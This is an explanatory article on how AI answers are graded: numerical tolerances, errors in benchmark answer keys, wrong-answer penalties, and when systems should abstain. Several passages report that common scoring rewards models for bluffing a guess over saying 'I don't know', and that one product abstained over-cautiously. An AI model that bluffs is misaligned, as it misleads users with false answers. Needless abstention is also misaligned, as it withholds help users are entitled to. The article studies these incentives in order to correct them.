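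Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) report a much larger change in *From Scores to Steps*. When they regraded medical calculations, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. They object that a 5% margin on the final answer hides mistakes. They use a grading model to check the formula, the values taken from the patient note, the arithmetic and the final answer, and all four must be right. For the arithmetic, they allow an error of only 0.005 in an answer with two decimals. For an answer of 10.65, the old 5% margin is about a hundred times wider.

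The 19-point fall can't be attributed to the stricter tolerance alone, because the new procedure also fails answers that reach the right number by a wrong method. The paper's error counts for another model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that rounding plays a small part. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the graders found 757 formula errors and 426 arithmetic errors, but only 11 cases of bad rounding. Some of the arithmetic errors may have been small enough to fall within the old margin, so the counts don't show how much the stricter tolerance contributed.

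There is good reason to check the method as well as the final number, because any tolerance wide enough to accept a 2% rounding error will also accept a wrong method whose result happens to fall within 2%. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes an answer to a question about the force on a jug. The question concerned only the cork, but the answer calculated the force on the whole base. Its result was about 5,882 newtons, 2% above the reference value of 5,760, and the AI marker gave it full marks.

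### All-or-nothing grading and sudden jumps

An earlier dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones, centred on the effect of strict grading. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these sudden gains come from how researchers score the answers.

If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of an exact match rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement in the digits looks sudden in the exact-match score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 models with a measure that gives partial credit, the improvement looked gradual.

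Jason Wei, who had helped popularise the idea of emergence and later worked on SimpleQA, argued in reply that people want the exact answer to a sum, so a jump in exact matches is a real change in usefulness. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported that performance on some tasks stays near chance until a model predicts text well enough, even under a measure that gives partial credit. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because partial credit is better for predicting how a skill will develop, while exact match is better for deciding whether to rely on it today.

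Credit for correct digits is also different from a numerical tolerance. The numbers 19,999 and 20,000 differ by only 1, but their digits differ in every position. A single wrong digit can mean an error of 80,000, as when the answer is 90,000 instead of 10,000.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Every rule so far measures the distance to a reference answer, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the true value is 100, the reference is 110 and the tolerance is 5%. The grader accepts anything from 104.5 to 115.5, so it rejects the correct answer of 100 and accepts 115, which is 15% too high. Widening the tolerance to 10% lets the correct answer pass, which can hide the error in the reference, but the range is still centered on 110 and now includes answers as high as 121.

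Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA by giving 1,000 questions to a third person, after two others had already agreed on the answers. They found real problems with 2.8% of the questions and estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Typical causes were questions that did not specify driving or flying distance, and reputable sources that contradicted each other. Haas and colleagues later removed numeric questions whose sources differed from the reference by more than 5%. That screening is looser than much of their grading, so a question whose sources differ from the reference by 3% can stay in the benchmark and then be graded with an acceptable range of about 1%.

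Harder questions tend to be harder to check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers had selected text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, rather than a random sample, so this error rate can't be generalized to the whole benchmark.

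The most thorough audits concern MedCalc-Bench. To produce the benchmark's reference answers, GPT-4 extracted many of the patient details and scripts computed the results. Ye and colleagues had five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recompute each test answer from the patient note without seeing the original answer. The copies reached sufficient agreement on 887 of the 1,047 questions. The new answer differed from the old one by more than 5% in 220 cases, and the note lacked information the calculation needed in another 66. At least 27% of the reference answers were therefore likely wrong or impossible to compute.

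Three physicians then recomputed 50 of the most disputed cases, one physician per case. The new answers matched the physician's in 37 cases, and the original answers matched in 10. The original answers are surely more accurate overall than 10 in 50, because this sample was not typical. Ye and colleagues also used a tolerance in this comparison. They counted a one-point difference as agreement for point scores below 20, while MedCalc-Bench would mark it as an error.

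They also graded the same outputs of four recent models against both sets of answers. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Part of that gain arises because the new key treats "N/A" as correct when a note lacks the necessary data, whereas the original key requires a number. The new key comes mostly from a single AI model, so a mistake that all five copies share would survive the vote. Even so, the physicians' results make it unlikely that errors in the new key explain most of the gap.

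Wrong reference answers can harm models as well as distort scores, because developers also use them for training. In the same work, a small model trained on the old answers reached 38.4% accuracy on the physicians' cases, while a copy trained on the new answers reached 51.9%.

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) audited the benchmark's calculators and found more than 20 errors. In one of them, a misspelling of "liver disease" removed the points for that condition from every patient who had it. Other disagreements can't clearly be attributed to an error by either the model or the reference, because some medical formulas have several valid versions, and a model may use the 2009 version when the reference uses the one from 2021. The audit also examined 58 questions that a strong model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, still got wrong when given the formula. It attributed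 19 to the reference answers or the evaluation and 29 to the model, and left 10 undecided. These figures should be treated with some caution, since the model's own assessment of its failures informed the review. The corrected release still uses the 5% margin and the exact-match rule, so correcting the answers has changed the scores without any change in tolerance.

### Guard bands

Manufacturers have long had to judge products with inexact instruments. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, describes how to allow for this error with a guard band, a safety margin between the limit the product must meet and the limit the inspector applies. If a bolt may be at most 10.00 mm wide and the measurement is uncertain by 0.02 mm, a cautious inspector accepts only bolts that measure 9.98 mm or less. Few oversized bolts will get through, but the inspector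 will also reject some good ones. Where rejecting a good bolt is the worse mistake, the inspector can put the margin on the other side of the limit and accept bolts that measure slightly over 10.00 mm.

Graders could use the same idea when they know roughly how uncertain a reference answer is. With a tolerance of 5% and a reference that may be off by 2%, an answer within 3% of the reference is safely correct, one more than 7% away is safely wrong, and anything in between could be either. Of the eight answers in the table, four would pass (0, 0.5, 0.9 and 2%), two would fail (12 and 40%), and the ones with errors of 4% and 6% would be undecided. None of the benchmark rules described above has a guard band. Adding one would make some scores less precise, but it would stop graders from marking an answer right or wrong when the reference is too uncertain to tell.

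### Choosing a tolerance from the use of the answer

Chart benchmarks and MedCalc-Bench both allow a 5% error, although reading a bar chart and calculating a drug dose have little in common. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) is unusual in giving a reason for its tolerance. It measured how well people estimate values from charts without printed numbers, found that their estimates were consistently within 2%, and set its tolerance to match. This is a fair standard for comparing a system with a human reader, but it doesn't establish whether a 2% error is acceptable for a particular use.

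How much error to tolerate depends on the decision the answer will be used for. Doctors often treat an estimated kidney filtration rate below 60 as a sign of reduced kidney function. If a patient's true value is 58 and a system calculates 60.5, the error is about 4%, so the answer passes under a 5% tolerance even though it puts the patient on the wrong side of 60. If the true value is 110 and the system calculates 100, the error is 9% and the answer fails, although both values are well above 60. A tolerance based on this decision would be narrow around 60 and wider further away.

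The 2013 ISO standard for home blood glucose meters, for example, sets a limit of 15% at glucose levels of 100 milligrams per decilitre and above, and an absolute limit of 15 milligrams per decilitre below that. The two limits are equal at 100, so the allowed error does not jump there. If the 15% limit applied at every level, the allowed error would keep shrinking as glucose fell, to only 6 milligrams per decilitre at a level of 40.

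The standard also requires at least 99% of readings to fall in the two safest zones of an error grid, a chart that sorts pairs of true and measured values by the harm that could follow if the patient acted on the reading. For example, a reading of 180 when the true value is 60 is dangerous because the patient may take insulin, which lowers blood glucose, when they urgently need sugar.

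## How error penalties decide between guessing and abstaining

The harm an error can do also affects whether a system should answer at all. Scoring rules can express this with an error penalty, L. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a system's best answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

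Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is better when this average is above 0, which happens when p is greater than the confidence threshold t = L/(1 + L). The table shows the average score from answering at four penalties.

| Chance of being correct | L = 0 (t = 0) | L = 1 (t = 0.5) | L = 3 (t = 0.75) | L = 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
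| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An answer with an 80% chance of being correct is worth giving at L = 3 but not at L = 9. (The 2025 preprint from OpenAI lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as does the published version.)

With no penalty, the average score from answering is p, the probability that the answer is correct, which can't be negative. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a guess always exists if the list of plausible answers is finite and includes a correct one. For example, a system that picks a random date for each of 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about 3 right and 997 wrong. Its accuracy is 0.3%, higher than the 0% of a system that abstains every time.

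The rule goes back to Chow, whose 1970 paper describes the best way for a recognition machine to decide which characters to reject. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a loss of 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection. The machine should reject if its best guess has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the same rule with t = 1 − c, so a penalty of 3 corresponds to c = 0.25.

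Some users will find it easier to choose a permitted error rate δ than a penalty. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both lead to the same kind of strategy. The best system answers when its risk of error is below some cut-off and abstains when it is above, whether the user sets a penalty for abstaining, limits the error rate among answers or requires a minimum coverage.

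The confidence cut-off for a given δ can be lower than 1 − δ, because safer answers can make up for riskier ones. Suppose a system is 99% sure of its answers to 80 questions and 85% sure of its answers to another 20. If it answers all 100, it will make 3.8 errors on average, which is within a δ of 5%. A penalty of 19 would make it abstain on the last 20, because each answer must meet the threshold t separately, and t is 0.95 for that penalty.

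### Combining the penalty with the tolerance

For a numerical question, p depends on the tolerance κ, as it did for the tower's height earlier. Suppose a system's uncertainty about a quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 units. Its best guess is the centre of the curve, and the table shows what that guess is worth.

| Tolerance κ | Chance of being correct | Average score at L = 3 | Average score at L = 9 |
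|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.20 | −2.21 | −7.03 |
| 5 units | 0.79 | 0.15 | −1.11 |
| 10 units | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

At a penalty of L = 3, the system should answer if the tolerance is 5 or 10 units, and at L = 9 only if it is 10. Answering becomes the better choice at a tolerance of about 4.6 units when L = 3 and 6.6 units when L = 9. Tripling the penalty therefore has the same effect on the decision as tightening the tolerance by about 30%. A system that assumes a tolerance of 10 units when the grader uses 5 will answer at L = 9 and lose 1.11 points on average.

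A single penalty also treats every error outside the tolerance alike, so with κ = 10, missing by 11 units incurs the same penalty as missing by 1,000. OpenAI's preprint acknowledges this limitation, calling the division into correct, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but argues that three categories are still better than two.

The rule that Franc and colleagues describe compares the expected loss from answering with the penalty for abstaining, so it can handle errors of different sizes by assigning larger losses to larger errors. If the loss is the square of the error, the best guess in the example has an expected loss of 16 (the standard deviation squared), and the system should answer only if the penalty for abstaining is more than 16. A loss that grows with the error removes the need for a tolerance, but someone still has to decide how fast it should grow and how large the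 penalty for abstaining should be on the same scale.

### Believing truth and avoiding error

Philosophers arrived at the same formula by asking when a person should believe something. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James gave two commandments for anyone who wants knowledge: believe truth and shun error. The two conflict. Dorst observes in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* that a person could fully obey the first by believing everything and the second by believing nothing.

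In *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), Richard Pettigrew expresses the commandments numerically. A true belief earns a reward R, a false one incurs a penalty W, and suspending judgment earns 0. When W is larger than R, belief is permissible if the probability is at least W/(W + R). With R = 1 and W = 2, for example, a person must be at least two-thirds confident that God exists for the belief to be permissible. Setting R to 1 and calling the penalty L gives L/(1 + L), the same threshold as in a test. According to *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014), the philosopher Carl Hempel had already noticed the case of equal weights, where the threshold is 0.5.

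The match with tests is imperfect because a person can hold many beliefs at once, while a test usually accepts one answer per question. If R is larger than W, the threshold falls below 0.5, and someone who is 50% confident of rain could believe both that it will rain and that it won't. On a test, a penalty below 1 doesn't create this contradiction, but it can make an answer worth giving even when it is probably wrong.

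A long answer can be likely to contain a mistake even when each of its claims is very probable. In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) imagines an author who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She believes every claim in her new book but also believes that the book contains a mistake, as every earlier book on the subject did. A threshold permits all of these beliefs, because each one can be very probable on its own. Isaac Levi also weighed truth against error in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), but he required a person to believe whatever follows from their other beliefs, which rules out her position. Dorst says this requirement is the only reason Levi did not end up with a simple threshold.

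A chatbot that writes a biography is in the same position as the author. If the biography makes 20 claims, each 98% likely to be true, as in the earlier example, the chance that they are all true is only about 67%. At L = 3, the chatbot does better to write the biography if the grader penalises each false claim, but to abstain if the grader gives a single mark for the whole text.

Philosophers disagree more about who may set the weights than about the formula. W. K. Clifford claimed in 1877 that it is always wrong for anyone to believe something on insufficient evidence. James replied that leaving a question open is also a decision and risks missing a truth, so a person may reasonably care more about finding truths than about avoiding errors. Dorst ties the weights to what matters in the context, so the threshold can differ between propositions as well as between situations.

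James's argument is harder to apply to a chatbot. A person who believes too readily often bears the consequences, but when a chatbot answers too readily, its user does. This is a reason to let the user, or someone acting for the user, choose the penalty.

### Risk aversion in exams

Human exams have long penalized wrong answers. OpenAI's preprint lists the Indian JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. The exam instructions state the penalty, so students can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

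Suppose an exam has five options per question, gives one point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. The threshold for guessing is then 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A blind guess has a 20% chance of being right, so it neither gains nor loses points on average. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance among the remaining four, so a guess earns 0.0625 points on average.

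That calculation assumes that students care only about their average score, but some dislike the risk of losing points. If a student can rule out one option on each of 40 questions, guessing on all of them gains her 2.5 points on average, but she has about an 18% chance of scoring lower than if she had left them blank. A cautious student might leave them blank and score lower than an equally knowledgeable student who guesses. The penalty removes the reward for blind guessing, but it makes the score depend partly on the student's attitude to risk.

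Pettigrew distinguishes two things that can make someone cautious: a heavier penalty for being wrong, and the rule they use to choose, such as one that gives the worst outcome more weight than its probability warrants. He considers nine rival hypotheses, with no evidence favouring any of them and a penalty three times the reward. Each has a probability of one in nine, far below the 0.75 that the usual calculation requires for belief, so a person should not believe any of them. But someone who ignores probabilities and puts more than three-quarters of the weight on the best outcome must pick one and believe it. Stating a penalty on a test sets only the first source of caution, so a system may still answer more or less often than the penalty warrants.

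### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Most AI benchmarks set L to 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten that appear on four well-known leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including *Humanity's Last Exam* and SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, which may include hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

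The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for influence and examined in mid-2025. One of the leaderboards draws on a much larger collection, which includes some tests that treat "I don't know" as correct. Developers have also started to use penalties. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so L is 1.

*Humanity's Last Exam* also reports calibration error, but a low calibration error doesn't mean that the model was right to answer rather than abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, assign 0% confidence to each answer and have a calibration error of zero.

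Better models with web search will need to guess less often, but the incentive to guess will remain. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, and with L = 0 a model still gains by guessing at those.

### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Their instructions award 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. This is the penalty rule on a different scale, since subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L. They chose this version because a reader can immediately see from "abstaining earns 75% credit" that it is best to answer only when more than 75% sure.

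An experiment published in *Nature* in May 2026 tested whether open rubrics would reward developers for reducing hallucinations. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with and without a simple consistency check. For the check, a model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows each model's average score without and with the check.

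| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.61, but its wrong answers also fall, from about 28% of the questions to 9%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would miss this drop in wrong answers. The check loses about 10 correct answers for every 19 wrong ones it prevents, so it is worthwhile at any penalty above roughly 0.5 per wrong answer.

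When the question states the rule, the check raises every model's score, including at the higher penalties of 3 and 9. At L = 0, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so the check instead has the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains there show that a second attempt can improve accuracy, not that abstaining can.

Stating the rule also changed some scores even without the check. Claude Opus 4.5 had been declining about a third of the questions, so its ordinary accuracy understated what it knew. When the question said that errors carried no penalty, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

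The experiment tested incentives on one benchmark, with one way of reducing hallucinations. It does not show that developers would respond to those incentives. The check also requires three calls to the model for each question instead of one, and the scores don't reflect the extra calls.

### Scoring products that look up their answers

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer when scoring three commercial products that search a collection of documents before answering. At this penalty, a product should answer only if it is at least 80% confident. They asked each product the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified three times, using the same 1,000 documents, but did not tell the products the scoring rule.

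The documents turned out to lack the answers to 18 of the questions. The researchers counted any answer to these as an error worth −4, even if it was true, because the product must have drawn it from the model's memory and not from the documents. The table's last column gives the results without this rule, based on the researchers' published counts.

| Product | Correct | Abstained | Reported score at L = 4 | Score without the special rule |
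|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 | 0.872 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 | 0.777 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's product scores higher at L = 4 because it gave fewer wrong answers. The gap is 0.069 in the reported scores but 0.024 without the special rule, so most of it comes from counting true answers as errors.

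According to do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's product also leads at penalties (L) of 1, 2, 4 and 9, and CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at 9. Without the special rule, neither result fully holds, because Gemini leads at L = 1, is almost level with OpenAI's product at L = 2, and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai even at L = 9.

The special rule makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own documents. Gemini answered 53 of the 54 times it was asked one of the 18 questions, and answering this often could produce many false answers on private documents, where the model's memory is unlikely to help. The researchers say they have not tested this. They work for CustomGPT.ai, but its product came last of the three at L = 4, and they released their data so others can check the results. Unlike the other two products, CustomGPT.ai's received no explicit instruction to decline when the documents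 lacked the answer.

### When nobody has stated the stakes

Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are more realistic, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident they want it to be. A test with open rubrics could show that a model can adjust to a stated penalty, but not that it will choose a sensible one by itself.

OpenAI's preprint says the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the likely harm, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the users, so developers would struggle to agree on one. It argues that stating a threshold in each question at least makes grading fair and objective, even if the threshold is arbitrary or random. One model can then be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does well at high penalties and a bold one at low penalties, so neither is best overall. Kalai and colleagues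 also suggest testing whether a model can judge the stakes for itself by leaving the penalty unstated and scoring each question by its context, though they note that assessing different harms would be difficult.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models don't specify the size of the penalty either. They rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues. Any penalty above 0 fits that ranking. A penalty of 0.01 would have a model answer when it is at least 1% confident, while a penalty of 99 would have it abstain unless it is at least 99% confident.

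Abstaining can also do harm, which a score of 0 doesn't reflect. If abstaining carries a penalty of a points, answering has the higher expected score when p is greater than (L − a)/(1 + L). At L = 3, a 1-point penalty for abstaining lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. Someone who can look up the answer in a minute loses little when a chatbot declines, but someone who must act immediately may be better off with an uncertain answer than with none. If the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold falls to 0, and the system should always give its best guess.

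A system can also abstain when it could have answered. About 11% of CustomGPT.ai's abstentions included citations to documents its search had found, and Do Rosario and colleagues class these as over-caution. A citation does not prove that the document contained the answer, so some of these abstentions may have been justified.

Users may also prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", which gives developers a commercial reason to discourage abstaining. If users rate replies as soon as they read them and can't tell which ones are false, a plausible false answer earns the same rating as a correct one, which amounts to a penalty of −1. Answering then scores higher than abstaining at every level of confidence. Such ratings would reward bluffing even more than accuracy does, because accuracy gives no points for a wrong answer. Asking users to rate replies after they have learned the correct answer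 would better measure how much false answers harm them.

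## How a system decides that it should not answer

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The system produces a candidate answer and estimates the probability that the answer is within the tolerance κ. If the estimate is higher than the confidence threshold t, the system answers; otherwise, it abstains. Researchers call this selective prediction. The quality of the decision depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the estimate.

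### Trading coverage for fewer errors

A system might have candidate answers to ten questions, with confidences of 98, 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 50, 35 and 20%. Only the answers at 80, 50, 35 and 20% are wrong. The table shows the effect of lowering the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
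| 75% | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 55% | 70% | 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 45% | 80% | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 0% | 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answers against coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) treated this trade-off as the main characteristic of a system that can decline to answer. If the confidences carried no information, the curve would stay near 40% at every coverage. If every correct answer had a higher confidence than every wrong one, the curve would stay at 0% until the system had given all six correct answers, and then rise. The curve here lies between the two, and it dips where lowering the cut-off from 75% to 55% adds two correct answers and no wrong ones.

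The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If the system halved all of them, the curve would stay the same, but at t = 0.75 the system would decline every question, because its highest confidence would be 49%. To use t, a system needs calibrated confidence as well as a good ranking. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that being able to rank errors does not by itself certify the error rate among the answers a system gives.

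### Four ways to estimate confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. This takes almost no extra computation, but it measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 3-token answer has a probability of about 73% and a 30-token answer about 4%, even if both state the same fact.

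*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in Google's Gemini Pro. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with mostly short answers, token probabilities worked about as well as checking whether repeated answers agreed. The probabilities did considerably worse on Temporal Sequences, whose puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere often draw long answers.

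Multiple-choice questions avoid the length problem because the answer is a single letter, but training can still distort the probabilities. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared open models before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Overconfidence rose by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the difference disappeared after a single adjustment per model that made all its probabilities less extreme.

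Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is just text the model has learned to write. The models in Moon's tests reported confidence close to the maximum for most answers. They were only about 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold t than when it was below.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a related method, P(True), in 2022. The model judges whether its own answer is correct, and the probability it assigns to the option "true" is the estimate. This estimate also needs correcting before use. Moon found that at t = 0.75, answering whenever the raw P(True) exceeded t scored only 0.65 points per question, while always abstaining scores 0.75.

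The system can answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how many answers match. This agreement depends less on wording. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues took one main answer and ten randomly sampled ones, and had the model judge how many of the ten meant the same as the main one.

When answers are numbers, the count of matching samples depends on how close two answers must be to match. If a system first gives a tower's height as 120 metres, and five more samples give 119, 121, 124, 126 and 135, then two of the five (40%) match the first answer within 1 metre, three (60%) within 5 and four (80%) within 10. The matching distance should depend on the error tolerance κ but need not equal it. With κ = 5 and a true height of 120, the answers 115 and 125 are both correct but 10 metres apart. A matching distance of 5 would treat them as disagreeing, while a distance of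 10 would let the correct answer 125 match the wrong answer 135.

Matching is harder for text. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand to test how well automatic rules could tell whether an answer matched the reference. A rule that counts shared words made no mistakes on TriviaQA but 13 on Temporal Sequences, where another common word-overlap measure made 45. When the model rated the similarity out of 10 and ratings of 7 or more counted as matches, the mistakes fell to 4. They also point out that "London" and "Paris" are equally good replies to a request for a European capital. A system that treats these replies as conflicting will underestimate its chance of being correct.

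Agreement between samples cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* tested a filter that combined three signals: whether three samples agreed, whether the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, and how many of the answer's words appeared in the supplied text. Two of the models received ten questions for which two sources contradicted each other. The filter let through an answer to seven of the ten because the model had picked one source and consistently repeated its claim.

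A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a question. Researchers train it on labeled examples. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on ten open models to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The probes were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own initial preference between answering and abstaining. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning, was right about 55% of the time.

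This comparison favours probes because the researchers trained them to make this distinction, while semantic entropy responds to any uncertainty about the answer. The probes' lead over the models' own preference also shrank from 12 percentage points to 7 on two unfamiliar sets of questions. Probes require access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots usually lack. Since the work covers only unanswerable questions, it doesn't show whether these probes can detect wrong answers to answerable ones.

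### Setting the cut-off on held-out questions

With any of these estimates, someone still has to choose a cut-off that keeps errors below the permitted rate δ. Conformal abstention does this with held-out questions, whose correct answers are known and which the system did not learn from. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues run the system on n such questions and choose the lowest cut-off that satisfies

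(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

where W is the number of wrong answers the system would give at that cut-off. With 199 held-out questions and δ = 5%, the cut-off may let through nine wrong answers. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next question wrong. With fewer than 19 held-out questions, no cut-off satisfies the formula at δ = 5%, so the system has to abstain every time.

In one test on Temporal Sequences, the permitted error rate was 10%. With 3,200 held-out questions, the system gave wrong answers to 8.2% of new questions and abstained on 11.7%. With only 15 held-out questions, it abstained on about half of the new questions on average, partly because the formula then allows no wrong answers.

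The guarantee applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the error rate among answered questions can be higher. The formula relies on this share never rising when the cut-off is raised. The error rate among answered questions can rise, as in the table above, where it goes from 14% to 20% when the cut-off is raised from 55% to 75%.

Other methods directly control the error rate among the answers a system gives. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one that replaces the observed error rate with a cautious upper estimate, and proposes another for large samples.

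Any such guarantee is also an average over questions. A system could meet a 5% limit by getting 2% wrong on nine-tenths of the questions and 32% wrong on the rest. A user who mostly asks the harder questions would see an error rate far above 5%.

A guarantee does not make a weak model useful either. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that a model that is wrong more than 10% of the time on the material it will face cannot get its error rate down to 10% without abstaining heavily, whatever the cut-off. It also reports that informal rules for when to abstain missed the user's error target in 7.5 to 12.5% of the settings tested.

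*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum coverage, the share of questions a system must answer, so that a system can't pass by abstaining on nearly everything. The procedure issues a certificate only if it can certify that the system will meet this minimum and keep the error rate among its answers below a limit.

All these guarantees assume some connection between the held-out questions and the new ones, usually exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new questions was equally likely. Exchangeability fails if, for example, a company sets the cut-off on last year's customer questions and then launches a new product. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its cut-offs on held-out questions but claims no conformal guarantee because exchangeability may not hold.

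Liu and colleagues allow the mix of questions to change, as long as the chance of error on any given question stays the same. In 1,024 simulated settings, their procedure issued 583 certificates when it was given the exact change in the mix, and none proved false. When it had to estimate the change, it issued only 8. In a test on real data, they calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and applied the result to questions about news articles, where the procedure did not certify the system.

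### Learning by saying "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, studies a learner that improves each time it abstains, whereas a chatbot usually learns nothing from abstaining. For every input, the learner must either give an answer within κ of the truth or say "I don't know", after which it observes an outcome. The framework, called KWIK, limits how many times the learner may say "I don't know" and suits problems in which the learner's choices affect what it observes.

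A simple case is a learner that has to state how often a coin lands heads. It says "I don't know" and watches a flip, again and again, until it has enough flips to estimate the frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance that an estimate from m flips misses by more than κ to 2e^(−2mκ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2/δ) / (2κ²)

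At δ = 0.05, the learner needs 185 abstentions for κ = 0.1 and 738 for κ = 0.05. Halving the tolerance κ quadruples the number of abstentions, but reducing δ to 0.01 at κ = 0.1 raises the number only from 185 to 265. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every coin. For a fair coin, the usual normal approximation gives about 96 flips at κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

Here δ is the chance that the learner's estimate is bad, not the share of its answers that are wrong. Once the learner stops abstaining, it gives the same estimate every time, so its answers are either all within the tolerance or all wrong. There is at least a 95% chance that they are all within it.

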